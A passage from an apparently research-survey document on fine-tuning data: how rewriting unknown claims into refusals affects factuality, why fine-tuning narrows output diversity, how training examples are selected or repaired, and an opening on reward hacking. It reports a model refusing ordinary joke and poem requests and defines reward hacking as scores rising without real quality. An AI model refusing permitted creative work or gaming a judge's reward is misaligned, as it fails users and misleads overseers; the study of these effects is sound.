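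The refusals were well chosen. The ordinary model wrote biographies of 248 of the 252 people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined to describe, and in 224 of these, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it falsely described Maja Jager as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision, making one true claim and 21 false ones, while the Recall Rewrite model responded that it had insufficient information. On a second test, with a more varied set of 500 subjects, the Recall Rewrite model refused 55 requests, but the ordinary model's responses to eight of these were at least 70% true. One of the eight was about the drug Lovenox, which the ordinary model described without error.

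The Recall Rewrite model also refused some requests that need no facts. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable constraints, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. The training data probably encouraged this, since the rewriting had replaced the response to "Tell me a funny joke!" with a refusal.

### Do unknown claims cause the errors?

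Comparing the methods can't settle this, because the datasets differ in several ways. Becker and colleagues therefore built three versions of the Recall Rewrite data with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. They varied the proportion of known claims among those that needed knowledge. The results are again for biographies.

| Known claims in training | Claims per training response | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported |
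|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

This is good evidence that unknown claims make a model invent more. However, the effect wasn't proportional, since training on data in which half the claims were unknown hurt accuracy about as much as training on unknown claims alone. The number of claims per response also varied, and the test used only one base model.

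All three models trained on 302 refusals, but only the one trained on known claims refused often. This may be because, as Kang and colleagues' experiment suggests, a model can't learn when to refuse if the ordinary responses in its training data also contain facts it doesn't know. It is then trained both to refuse and to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

Removing unknown claims isn't enough by itself either. When the researchers cut the refusals in the Recall Rewrite data to 100, the model refused only 66 biography requests, and the share of supported claims fell to 43.9%. UNITcut did slightly better, at 45.1%, and produced far more true facts.

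### Truthfulness against informativeness

Compared with training on the original responses, Recall Rewrite led to about 7,000 fewer false claims and about 2,500 fewer true ones. That tradeoff is good for someone who needs to rely on every sentence, but poor for someone who wants leads to check. UNITcut led to about 2,900 fewer false claims and lost almost no true ones, so it is the better choice when coverage matters. Becker and colleagues could also shift the balance by changing the rule for what counts as "known". Stricter rules generally produced fewer supported claims, but those made up a higher share of the total.

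Responses by experts and stronger models make the problem worse, because they contain more facts that a small model doesn't know. Gudibande and colleagues warned of this risk when they fine-tuned small models on ChatGPT's answers. Responses based on retrieved documents carry the same risk. Gekhman and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on such responses made a model less factual than fine-tuning on responses from the base model alone. This might help explain why Zhu and colleagues' document-based answers led to lower TruthfulQA scores than answers with fabricated details.

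Developers can still use expert responses. They can remove the unfamiliar facts and keep the expert's structure and reasoning, or they can put the facts in the prompt, for instance by attaching the expert's source. With the facts in the prompt, the model learns to use information it is given, and Becker and colleagues don't count claims that the prompt supplies as needing stored knowledge. If the model has to learn the facts themselves, continued pretraining on many documents works better than SFT, and self-distillation may limit what the model forgets.

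A filter that keeps only the facts a base model always recalls would remove useful training examples. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the best facts to train on were those the base model recalled only some of the time.

Developers also have to repeat part of the work for each base model, because each has learned different facts. Recall Rewrite cost $44 for its 3,468 examples. At that rate, the 2.15 million SFT prompts for Olmo 3 would cost about $27,000, which a large developer could easily afford. Larger base models should have learned more of what experts write, leaving developers fewer claims to remove, but Becker and colleagues tested only models with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

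## Does fine-tuning make answers more alike?

A model could write the same wedding toast for everyone who asks and still pass a fact check, a rubric and a preference vote, because these score one response at a time and can't detect repetition. When a question has many good answers, the range of answers a model gives is part of its quality. A narrow range is a problem for someone who wants twenty ideas, though not for someone who asks once.

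### How training treats equally good answers

Suppose "Write a metaphor about time" has two equally good answers, a river and a thief, and 60% of the example responses to it use the river. If the model gives the river a probability of $q$, the average SFT loss from this choice is:

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

This is smallest at $q = 0.6$. At its optimum, SFT therefore reproduces the mix in the data.

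In practice the mix is usually narrower. Jiang and colleagues note that datasets rarely include several distinct responses to the same prompt. If the only response to this prompt uses the river, the loss is smallest when the model always picks the river. The model's answers still vary somewhat because it also learns from similar prompts with different responses, but after repeated passes over the data it can memorize which response belongs to which prompt. Using a single teacher model to write the responses narrows the mix before training begins. If the teacher picks the river nine times out of ten, a student that copies it perfectly will too.

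Training on a score has a different optimum. Developers often maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the starting model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $p_0$ and $p$ are the model's probabilities before and after training, and a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum by setting the derivative for each response to zero:

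$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for $p(y)$ gives:

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose three answers start out equally likely, their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The first answer becomes $e^{0.1/0.05} = e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as each of the others, so the probabilities become about 79%, 11% and 11%. With $\beta = 0.5$ they would be 38%, 31% and 31%. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that developers commonly use a $\beta$ of 0.001. At that value, the same gap of 0.1 makes one answer over $10^{43}$ times as likely as another.

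A gap that small may only be error in the reward model. If the rewards are exactly equal, the answers keep their original proportions whatever $\beta$ is, so a good answer that was rare stays rare.

A real model may do worse than this optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't represent the optimum exactly. When $\beta$ is small, training tends to push such a model towards fewer and fewer valid outputs, because a model that always repeats one valid answer also earns almost the full reward.

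Raters can add to the narrowing if they favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model the reward as true quality plus $\alpha \log p_0(y)$, a bonus for text that the base model finds probable. Putting this reward into the formula gives:

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If three equally good answers start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a $\gamma$ of 2 changes them to 78%, 20% and 2%. To test for the bonus, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses in the HelpSteer dataset that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the more probable text, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. But equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear text may be more probable, so part of the estimate may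 reflect real quality.

### Sameness within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues measured how similar models' answers are on 100 open-ended prompts from WildChat. They collected 50 responses to each prompt from each of 25 models, using settings that allow a lot of randomness. They converted each response into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means identical.

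The average similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt combinations. The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases, and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will be far more alike than that. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they examined pairs of answers that used different ideas for the same prompt, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. Depending on how they identified different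 ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The excess similarity is therefore real, but much smaller than the original comparison suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of responses, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver. When a language model labelled each response in the original data by what it compared time to, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. In new responses from 15 more recent models, 80.5% used a river. The relabelling makes the original responses look more uniform than Jiang and colleagues described, although time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

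Neither paper shows how varied people's answers would be. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out but suspected that language models had written most of the crowdsourced responses, so they didn't use the pilot. Comparing a model's answers with people's could also show that the model's answers vary too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines collapse as outputs that are more alike than those of the target population, and reports that some models' outputs are less alike than their target's.

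### Comparing one model at each stage

To test whether fine-tuning makes answers more alike, researchers have to compare a finished assistant with its own base model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, made this comparison for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a version from every stage. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in 15 sets of tasks and measured diversity as the average distance between the responses' sentence embeddings. The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference data without a separate reward model. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

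| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep first loss of diversity to the reasoning version's SFT data, about 2.3 million examples written by only two teacher models. The chat version's SFT started from that less diverse model and raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's. The 38% in the table is the loss that remained after this second round of SFT. SFT can therefore increase diversity as well as reduce it, which fits the idea that it reproduces the mix in its data.

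The researchers credit the wider range to the chat data's many sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. However, Olmo 3's developers had replaced many of the older models' responses with GPT-4.1's. The chat data also left out the reasoning and added examples of function calls. The number of teachers is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

The reinforcement learning stage did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Without that penalty, the formula predicts that answers will narrow severely wherever rewards differ, but diversity changed by only four or five points after SFT and DPO. Perhaps training stopped well short of its optimum.

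Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of different sizes for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and used an AI judge to label features such as the location, genre and main character's name. Larger base models produced more varied stories than smaller ones, but the assistant versions produced less varied stories as size increased. In separate SFT experiments, diversity fell as the models fitted the data more closely and as the researchers added examples. Larger models can fit the data more closely, which may explain why the larger assistant models produced less varied stories.

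### New words for the same ideas

A model can vary its wording without varying its ideas. On Karouzos and colleagues' creative writing prompts, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning version, while the distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The estimated number of effectively different stories in each set of 16 also fell, from 6.9 to about 2.6. The base model may have scored low on wording partly because it repeated phrases, as base models often do.

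An AI judge nevertheless preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The win rate rose while the stories became less varied because the judge did not have to assess the 16 stories as a set.

Embeddings are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, such as telling the model it is a poet known for startling imagery. The poet prompt more than tripled one embedding measure, from 13.8 to 44.8. But when a language model labelled the responses by core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance. The most common idea's share of the responses that the labeller could classify did fall, from 48% to about 35%. With the strongest rewordings, however, the labeller couldn't classify 39% to 45% of responses, up from 20%, so the rewordings may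 have produced new ideas that it missed, or text with no clear idea.

### Does narrowing only remove bad answers?

Some loss of variety is welcome. A base model's 16 answers to a mathematics problem may differ because half of them are wrong, and its stories may differ because some are off topic. Defenders of fine-tuning can argue that it mostly removes wrong and off-topic answers.

Karouzos and colleagues tested this on tasks with checkable results, as a stand-in for open-ended tasks. They measured diversity again among only the correct responses and calculated how much of the original drop remained. If fine-tuning had removed only errors, none of the drop would remain.

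| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct responses |
|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable constraints) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | under 10% |

The defence therefore works well for one set of programming problems and badly for IFEval, the benchmark here whose prompts are most like ordinary requests. A response can meet IFEval's constraints and still be poor in other ways, so some of that 83% may also come from removing bad answers.

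Variety among correct answers is useful when a developer samples many answers and takes the most common one, a method called majority voting. Two Olmo versions each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Majority voting added 15 percentage points for the version whose correct answers were about twice as diverse, and 7 for the other.

For stories and advice, no test can pick out the correct responses. Researchers could instead list the ideas that the base model offers but the fine-tuned assistant no longer does. The assistant could write up both these lost ideas and the ones it still offers, so that the writing is equally polished, and people could rate them without knowing which were which. If the lost ideas were rated as highly as the others, fine-tuning would have removed good answers. If they were rated lower, that would support the defence that fine-tuning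 removes weaker answers, provided that the raters weren't simply favouring familiar ideas.

### Ways to keep the range

Prompting is the easiest remedy. *Verbalized Sampling* asks a model for several responses, typically five, and a probability for each. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. The researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, but quality fell when they asked for too many responses at once.

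Asking for probabilities may not be what makes Verbalized Sampling increase variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with asking for all the answers, using simple questions that have many right answers. With up to 50 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 90% of the possible answers and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 69%. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories together increased variety, but the assistants' stories were still much less varied than those of their base models.

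Other remedies change the SFT loss. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) introduces GEM, a loss that matches the data while keeping the model's probabilities spread out. When the researchers drew repeated samples, Llama-3.1-8B trained with GEM scored 5 points higher on chat and 8 points higher on programming than with the ordinary loss. These gains don't show whether a single response, which is all most users see, gets better or worse. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses focal loss, which multiplies a token's ordinary loss by $(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $k$ is a setting. With $k = 2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 counts for 1% of its usual loss, so training does little to raise that probability further.

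In reward training, developers can change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues pick a threshold for a good answer and take the most probable answer above it, $z$, as an anchor. Every answer above the threshold then receives:

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log p_0(z) - \log p_0(y)\right)$$

The second term offsets an answer's rarity, so all good answers end up equally likely. With a threshold of 0.85, the three answers from the earlier example would each have a probability of one third. The researchers report better quality and diversity in both language models and models that design molecules. However, the method makes all answers above the threshold equally likely even if some are better, and it promotes a bad answer as strongly as a good one if the reward model overrates it.

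*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each reward by the answer's current probability. Without a penalty, each answer's probability then becomes proportional to its reward, which gives 36%, 32% and 32% in the example. Every poor answer with a positive reward also gets some probability, and an open-ended prompt has far more poor answers than good ones.

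Developers can also change the training data. According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), DivPO favours rare but high-quality responses when it builds preference data, and Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid outputs for a task. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) tests how well the resulting models adapt to examples in a prompt. These models matched their pretrained versions in 28 of 33 free-text comparisons, did better in four and did worse in one. This is evidence that they kept their flexibility, but the test doesn't measure how good their answers are as chat.

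To keep answers diverse, Springer and colleagues begin in pretraining by putting a short description of the topic, domain and main entities before each document, so that the model learns to write a plan and then the text. During SFT they leave the plan out of the loss, which trains the model to answer well from a given plan without teaching it to prefer the plans in the SFT data. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the SFT model and its base model, and they report a better balance of diversity and quality than with ordinary SFT. Developers can't apply this method to an existing base model without further pretraining.

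Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to collect responses from several differently trained teachers. In their comparison, though, the chat version lost its lead in the later stages and ended up slightly less diverse than the version with two teachers.

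## How are good examples chosen when none can be marked right?

A developer who has collected responses from several sources still has to decide which to train on, usually without knowing which are right. Researchers have proposed many scores for this and call most of them measures of "quality". Under the usefulness standard, they can test that claim by training one copy of a base model on high-scoring examples and another on the same amount of other data. If the first copy isn't better, the score doesn't measure anything that matters for training.

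A comparison of selection methods can depend on whether researchers match the number of examples or the number of tokens. If long examples average 1,000 tokens and short ones 100, a model given 1,000 long examples trains on ten times as much text as a model given 1,000 short ones. Matching the number of examples therefore favours any score that rises with length. Matching the number of tokens would compare 1,000 long examples with 10,000 short ones.

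### Selection against chance

Early methods relied on ChatGPT's ratings. AlpaGasus (2023) kept the examples that ChatGPT rated above a threshold. Deita (2023) also had ChatGPT rewrite examples to make them better or more complex before rating them. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) notes that training on the examples such methods selected had worked better than training on the complete datasets, and that researchers had mostly tested selection methods on small datasets, each from a single source.

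Xia and colleagues tried selection on two much larger pools: OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples from 16 sources, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat. They left out methods that need a stronger model's ratings because rating a million examples would cost too much, so AlpaGasus and Deita remain untested at that scale.

One of the methods they did test scores each example by its Instruction-Following Difficulty:

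$$\text{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{\ell(y \mid x)}{\ell(y)}$$

Here $\ell(y \mid x)$ is the model's average loss per token on the response with the instruction, and $\ell(y)$ is the loss without it. If the instruction lowers the loss from 2.0 to 0.5, the score is 0.25. If it lowers the loss only to 1.8, the score is 0.9, and the method ranks this example higher because the model has more to learn about how the response follows from the instruction.

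Almost none of the methods significantly outperformed choosing the same number of examples at random. Xia and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quality when data comes from many sources. Random selection may do as well because it keeps the variety of the pool, while the highest-scoring examples resemble one another.

*Chasing Random* (2024) reports a similar result. In one comparison, it tests selection methods against the worst of several random samples, which gives the methods an advantage, but they are still not consistently competitive across datasets, budgets and benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the vast range of abilities involved in following instructions, since selected data can improve a few of them and weaken others.

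Selection works better when the developer knows exactly what the model should be good at. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), a method called LESS consistently beat the alternatives at a fixed training budget. LESS picks examples that would change the model's weights in much the same way as a few examples of the desired skill. But calculating those changes takes a lot of compute. With a 7-billion-parameter model doing the selection, LESS was worthwhile only when that compute was spread over 20 tasks. A chat assistant also has no single desired skill from which to take the examples that LESS needs.

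### Length and the share of tokens in the answer

Length is easy to measure. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) found that selecting a fixed number of examples with long responses worked well. Xia and colleagues also got stable improvements from filtering by length, especially with a weaker base model, Llama 3 8B. Both studies compared sets with the same number of examples, so the sets with long responses also contained more text.

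Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, matched tokens instead. They compared four scores:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Length | Tokens in the prompt and response together |
| Response ratio | Response tokens divided by prompt tokens |
| Semantic density | How rare the response's words are, on average |
| Alignment | Similarity in meaning between prompt and response, from sentence embeddings |

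A 20-token request for a toast that gets a 130-token response has a response ratio of 6.5. A 300-token restaurant review followed by the one-token label "positive" has a ratio of about 0.003.

For each score, the researchers sorted the examples from low to high, split the list into three parts of about equal token count, and fine-tuned a separate model on each part. With two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two datasets (Natural Instructions and FLAN), this took 48 training runs. They measured how well each model predicted held-out responses, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded its answers to 100 held-out prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

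Response ratio was the best predictor. In both datasets, models trained on the high-ratio examples predicted the held-out responses better than models trained on the rest. Alignment looked nearly as good on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN, models trained on the middle third by alignment did best. About half of FLAN's highest-ratio examples were in that middle third. When the researchers removed those examples and sorted the rest by alignment again, the middle third lost its advantage. Removing the best-aligned examples barely changed the results for response ratio. Alignment therefore seems to have worked partly because well-aligned examples often have high response ratios.

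Response ratio is less clearly a measure of quality. The last column below gives the rough share of tokens that belong to answers, calculated from the researchers' median lengths.

| Examples | Prompt tokens | Answer tokens | Share in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions, highest third | 134.5 | 9 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions, the rest | 162.5 | 1 | 0.6% |
| FLAN, highest third | 44 | 24.5 | 36% |
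| FLAN, the rest | 113.5 | 3 | 3% |

In SFT, a model learns mainly from the response tokens, so with the same total budget, the high-ratio models had roughly ten times as many tokens to learn from. This is useful to know because prompts also cost money to process. But a developer could get the same result from examples that have less prompt text and are otherwise no better.

The study has other limits. Each result comes from a single random seed, and no model was trained on randomly selected examples. The confidence intervals for Claude's grades overlapped heavily, so the models differed clearly only in how well they predicted the held-out text. Both datasets are collections of language tasks, where many answers are a single word or letter. In chat data, most responses are much longer than their prompts, and ranking by response ratio might simply favour long replies to short questions. Necula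 and colleagues advise against using any one score as a universal filter, since response ratio undervalues short correct answers.

### Text the model already finds likely

The largest comparison of SFT datasets found a different predictor. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained 1,070 models. Their main results cover ten base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. They measured the data's perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token:

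$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the response. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model generally led to larger gains on 12 benchmarks. Length was only modestly related to the gains, and topic similarity between the training data and a benchmark was also a weaker predictor than perplexity. Training on 20,000 examples did not consistently give higher accuracy than training on 1,000.

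LIMA's carefully chosen examples helped less than ordinary ones from Alpaca and UltraChat. This weakens the case for careful curation, but ten of the benchmarks have checkable answers, while LIMA's examples were chosen to produce good chat. Fine-tuning on FLAN made models worse on most tasks.

If FLAN's terse answers are poor training data for an assistant, Necula and colleagues may have found the part of FLAN most like chat. The two predictors, length and perplexity, could also overlap. Most words in a long answer follow fairly predictably from the words before them, whereas the model has to work out a one-word label from the prompt alone, so longer answers would tend to have lower perplexity per token. Neither study tests for this overlap.

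Harada and colleagues' finding, which favours text that the model can easily absorb, also conflicts with some of the methods that Xia and colleagues tested. Those methods select text that the model can still learn something from. Difficulty scores favour responses that the instruction does little to predict, and one method keeps the examples with the highest total loss. The two approaches can't both be right as general rules, but Harada and colleagues compared whole datasets, and a dataset that suits a model could still contain difficult examples worth keeping.

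Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, argue that ordinary perplexity is easy to fool. Very repetitive responses have low perplexity even when the model would hardly ever write that way itself, because each repetition is easy to predict from the last. Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, measures how closely a response matches the model's own style:

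1. The model answers a small set of questions, typically 50.
2. For each question, the researchers put the model's answer to a different question into the prompt as an example of style.
3. They calculate the perplexity of a candidate response after that prompt.
4. They average the results for each way of generating responses, such as asking Claude to answer directly or asking GPT-4o to reason step by step.
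5. They use the way with the lowest average to generate the full dataset.

Using the answer to a different question keeps the model from copying its own answer. In one case, Mistral 7B learned school mathematics better from step-by-step solutions than from Claude's direct answers (62.7% against 59.2%). Ordinary perplexity was lower for the direct answers (1.96 against 2.09), but self-aligned perplexity was lower for the step-by-step solutions (2.26 against 2.45).

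The average gain was small. Across all tasks, models trained on the chosen data reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for the average way of generating responses and about 63.5% for the best single way. The choice mattered more on tasks where additional training data helped a lot. All the tasks had known answers and stood in for open-ended ones. The teacher models saw the right answer before writing, so the experiment tests which wording suits a model rather than which responses are true.

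### Consistency of style

LIMA aimed for a uniform style of response, and a later method, SCAR (2025), ranks responses partly by how consistent their style is. Ren and colleagues provide a small test of whether uniformity helps. On three tasks, they compared 1,000 responses from the best single generation method with 1,000 drawn from several good methods.

| Task | Mistral 7B, single | Mistral 7B, mixed | Llama 3, single | Llama 3, mixed |
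|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 74.3% | 74.4% | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 67.5% | 68.6% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| API-Bank (using software tools) | 55.9% | 53.5% | 54.7% | 49.0% |

A single style was clearly better only on API-Bank, where the model has to write commands in an exact form. The comparison also favours the single style, since the researchers picked the best one after seeing the results. For open-ended chat, a uniform style has the further drawback of making a model's answers more alike.

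### Weak instructions

All of these scores treat the instruction as fixed, but a vague instruction can also spoil an example. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) studied this problem in preference training, using 32,000 instructions from the UltraFeedback dataset. For each instruction, the model wrote two responses and a reward model scored them. If either score was below a threshold, GPT-4o rated the instruction on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and whether anyone could answer it, and then rewrote it. The model then responded again, for up to three rounds.

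The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on different versions of the data with DPO. These are its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 11.9% |
| Low-scoring examples removed | 9.0% |
| Instructions paraphrased | 9.8% |
| Responses revised by a model | 11.8% |
| Weak instructions rewritten | 18.8% |

Removing examples made the model worse than training on everything, while rewriting the instructions made it considerably better. Filtering also left less data, so its low score doesn't mean the remaining examples were bad. The gain from rewriting was much smaller with another model, Mistral 7B (13.0% to 14.6%). Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten instructions kept the original intent. Only about 30% of the initial responses reached the threshold, so the method treated most examples as "weak" and rewrote their instructions.

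### Repairing examples instead of discarding them

Developers can also repair the responses. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) asked what to do when both the example responses and the people comparing responses are unreliable. They needed tasks with known answers to measure success, so they used school mathematics and database queries as stand-ins. They also used a set of ordinary and unsafe instructions, which an AI judge graded.

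Small models simulated unreliable writers. A small model learned a task from correct examples and then wrote responses, many of them wrong, to new prompts. A second copy learned to choose the better of two responses, and also made mistakes. Larger models, with 7 or 70 billion parameters, then trained on these responses and choices.

SFT still helped, and on new prompts the larger models were more accurate than the examples they had learned from, though less accurate than they would have been with correct examples. This fits the idea that example responses mainly draw out abilities the base model already has, and it is similar to the results of the experiments in which models learned from incorrect mathematical working.

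DPO on the unreliable comparisons then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. Ye and colleagues trace this to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weak penalty, training soon exploits the mistakes in the comparisons. A strong penalty prevents that, but it also prevents the large changes the model needs to unlearn errors from SFT. When they replaced the unreliable comparisons with perfect ones, a weak penalty worked best and DPO improved the model.

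Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same comparisons to improve the dataset:

1. Split the examples into two halves.
2. Fine-tune one model on each half.
3. Have each model write new responses to the prompts in the half it hasn't seen.
4. Have the unreliable judge compare each new response with the existing one.
5. Replace the existing response where the judge prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per round and starting with the judge's most confident choices.

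The researchers then fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the updated data, and repeat the process. Splitting the data matters because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in responses it has already trained on. Because each round starts from a fresh copy, errors from an earlier round persist only if they are still in the data.

Ye and colleagues write that the data improves as long as the judge picks the better response more than half the time. That is true only while the new responses are at least as good as the old ones. Consider the prompts where exactly one of the two responses is right. Let $u$ be the share of these where the existing response is right, and $c$ the chance that the judge picks the right one. If the judge's choice always stands, the share of right responses changes by:

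$$c - u$$

With $c = 0.6$, the data improves if $u = 0.4$ but gets worse if $u = 0.7$. As the dataset gets better, the judge has to get better too. Replacing only the responses the judge is most confident about should help, provided that the judge is more accurate when it is more confident.

Label refinement beat DPO in all four simulated settings, and in mathematics it helped a 70-billion-parameter model more than a 7-billion-parameter one. Replacing responses without the judge's comparison lowered performance.

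The researchers repeated the experiment with people in a hurry. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each response to 1,000 ordinary instructions, and others had up to a minute to compare two responses. One worker, asked to explain the concept of a random forest, described an unmapped woodland. The model's replacement correctly described a machine learning method. In each of two rounds, people preferred the model's response with at least moderate confidence for over 20% of the prompts. DPO improved the model this time, but more slowly or only up to a point, and label refinement did better. These results resembled the simulations with reliable comparisons, so hurried people may judge responses fairly well even when they write poor ones.

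### Quality or what judges like?

Using an AI judge's ratings seems the most direct way to find good examples, but if another AI judge then grades the trained model, a high grade may partly reflect biases the two judges share. *FineInstructions* allows a partial check because it compares models trained with and without such a filter. A small judge model rated each question-answer pair from 1 to 5 on whether the answer addressed the question without vague or repetitive text, and the developers kept pairs that scored 4 or more. They trained each model from scratch, using the same number of tokens for all models trained on a given collection.

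| Test | How graded | 23 billion tokens, without → with filter | 300 billion tokens, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval | Against a reference answer | 30.1% → 31.7% | 33.3% → 33.0% |
| MixEval-Hard | Against a reference answer | 20.2% → 19.2% | 21.8% → 21.8% |
| MT-Bench-101 | By a judge, out of 10 | 2.6 → 2.8 | 3.6 → 3.9 |
| AlpacaEval | Filtered model's win rate over the unfiltered one | 46.5% | 61.4% |

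With the larger collection, the filter raised both scores that depended on a judge's opinion and left accuracy against reference answers almost unchanged. We would expect this if the filter selects for a judge's taste. But a filter that removes rambling and malformed answers could also make a model clearer without teaching it more facts, and people would probably value that clarity. The judges didn't consistently favor the filtered model, which narrowly lost the direct comparison with the smaller collection.

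Tasks that need no judge provide the better evidence that selecting or repairing examples does more than match a judge's preferences. Ren and colleagues' choices raised accuracy slightly, and label refinement produced more correct sums and more working database queries. For open-ended responses, the evidence for these methods still depends on AI judges. Lee and colleagues used a reward model to find weak instructions and to label the preference data, then had AI judges grade the result. Even in Ye and colleagues' study with hurried workers, GPT-4o graded the final models. The workers' responses were generally shorter than GPT-4's, so some of the gain from replacing them could reflect a judge's bias toward longer answers.

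## What happens when a model is rewarded for judged quality?

A mistaken judge can do only limited harm when it selects SFT examples, because it chooses among responses that already exist. If it favours long answers, the dataset will contain too many of them, but none longer than those the developers collected. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A feature that the judge overrates then appears in more of the next responses, where it earns more reward. Reward hacking begins when the score rises in this way without an improvement in the quality that developers wanted to measure.

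Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the method compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

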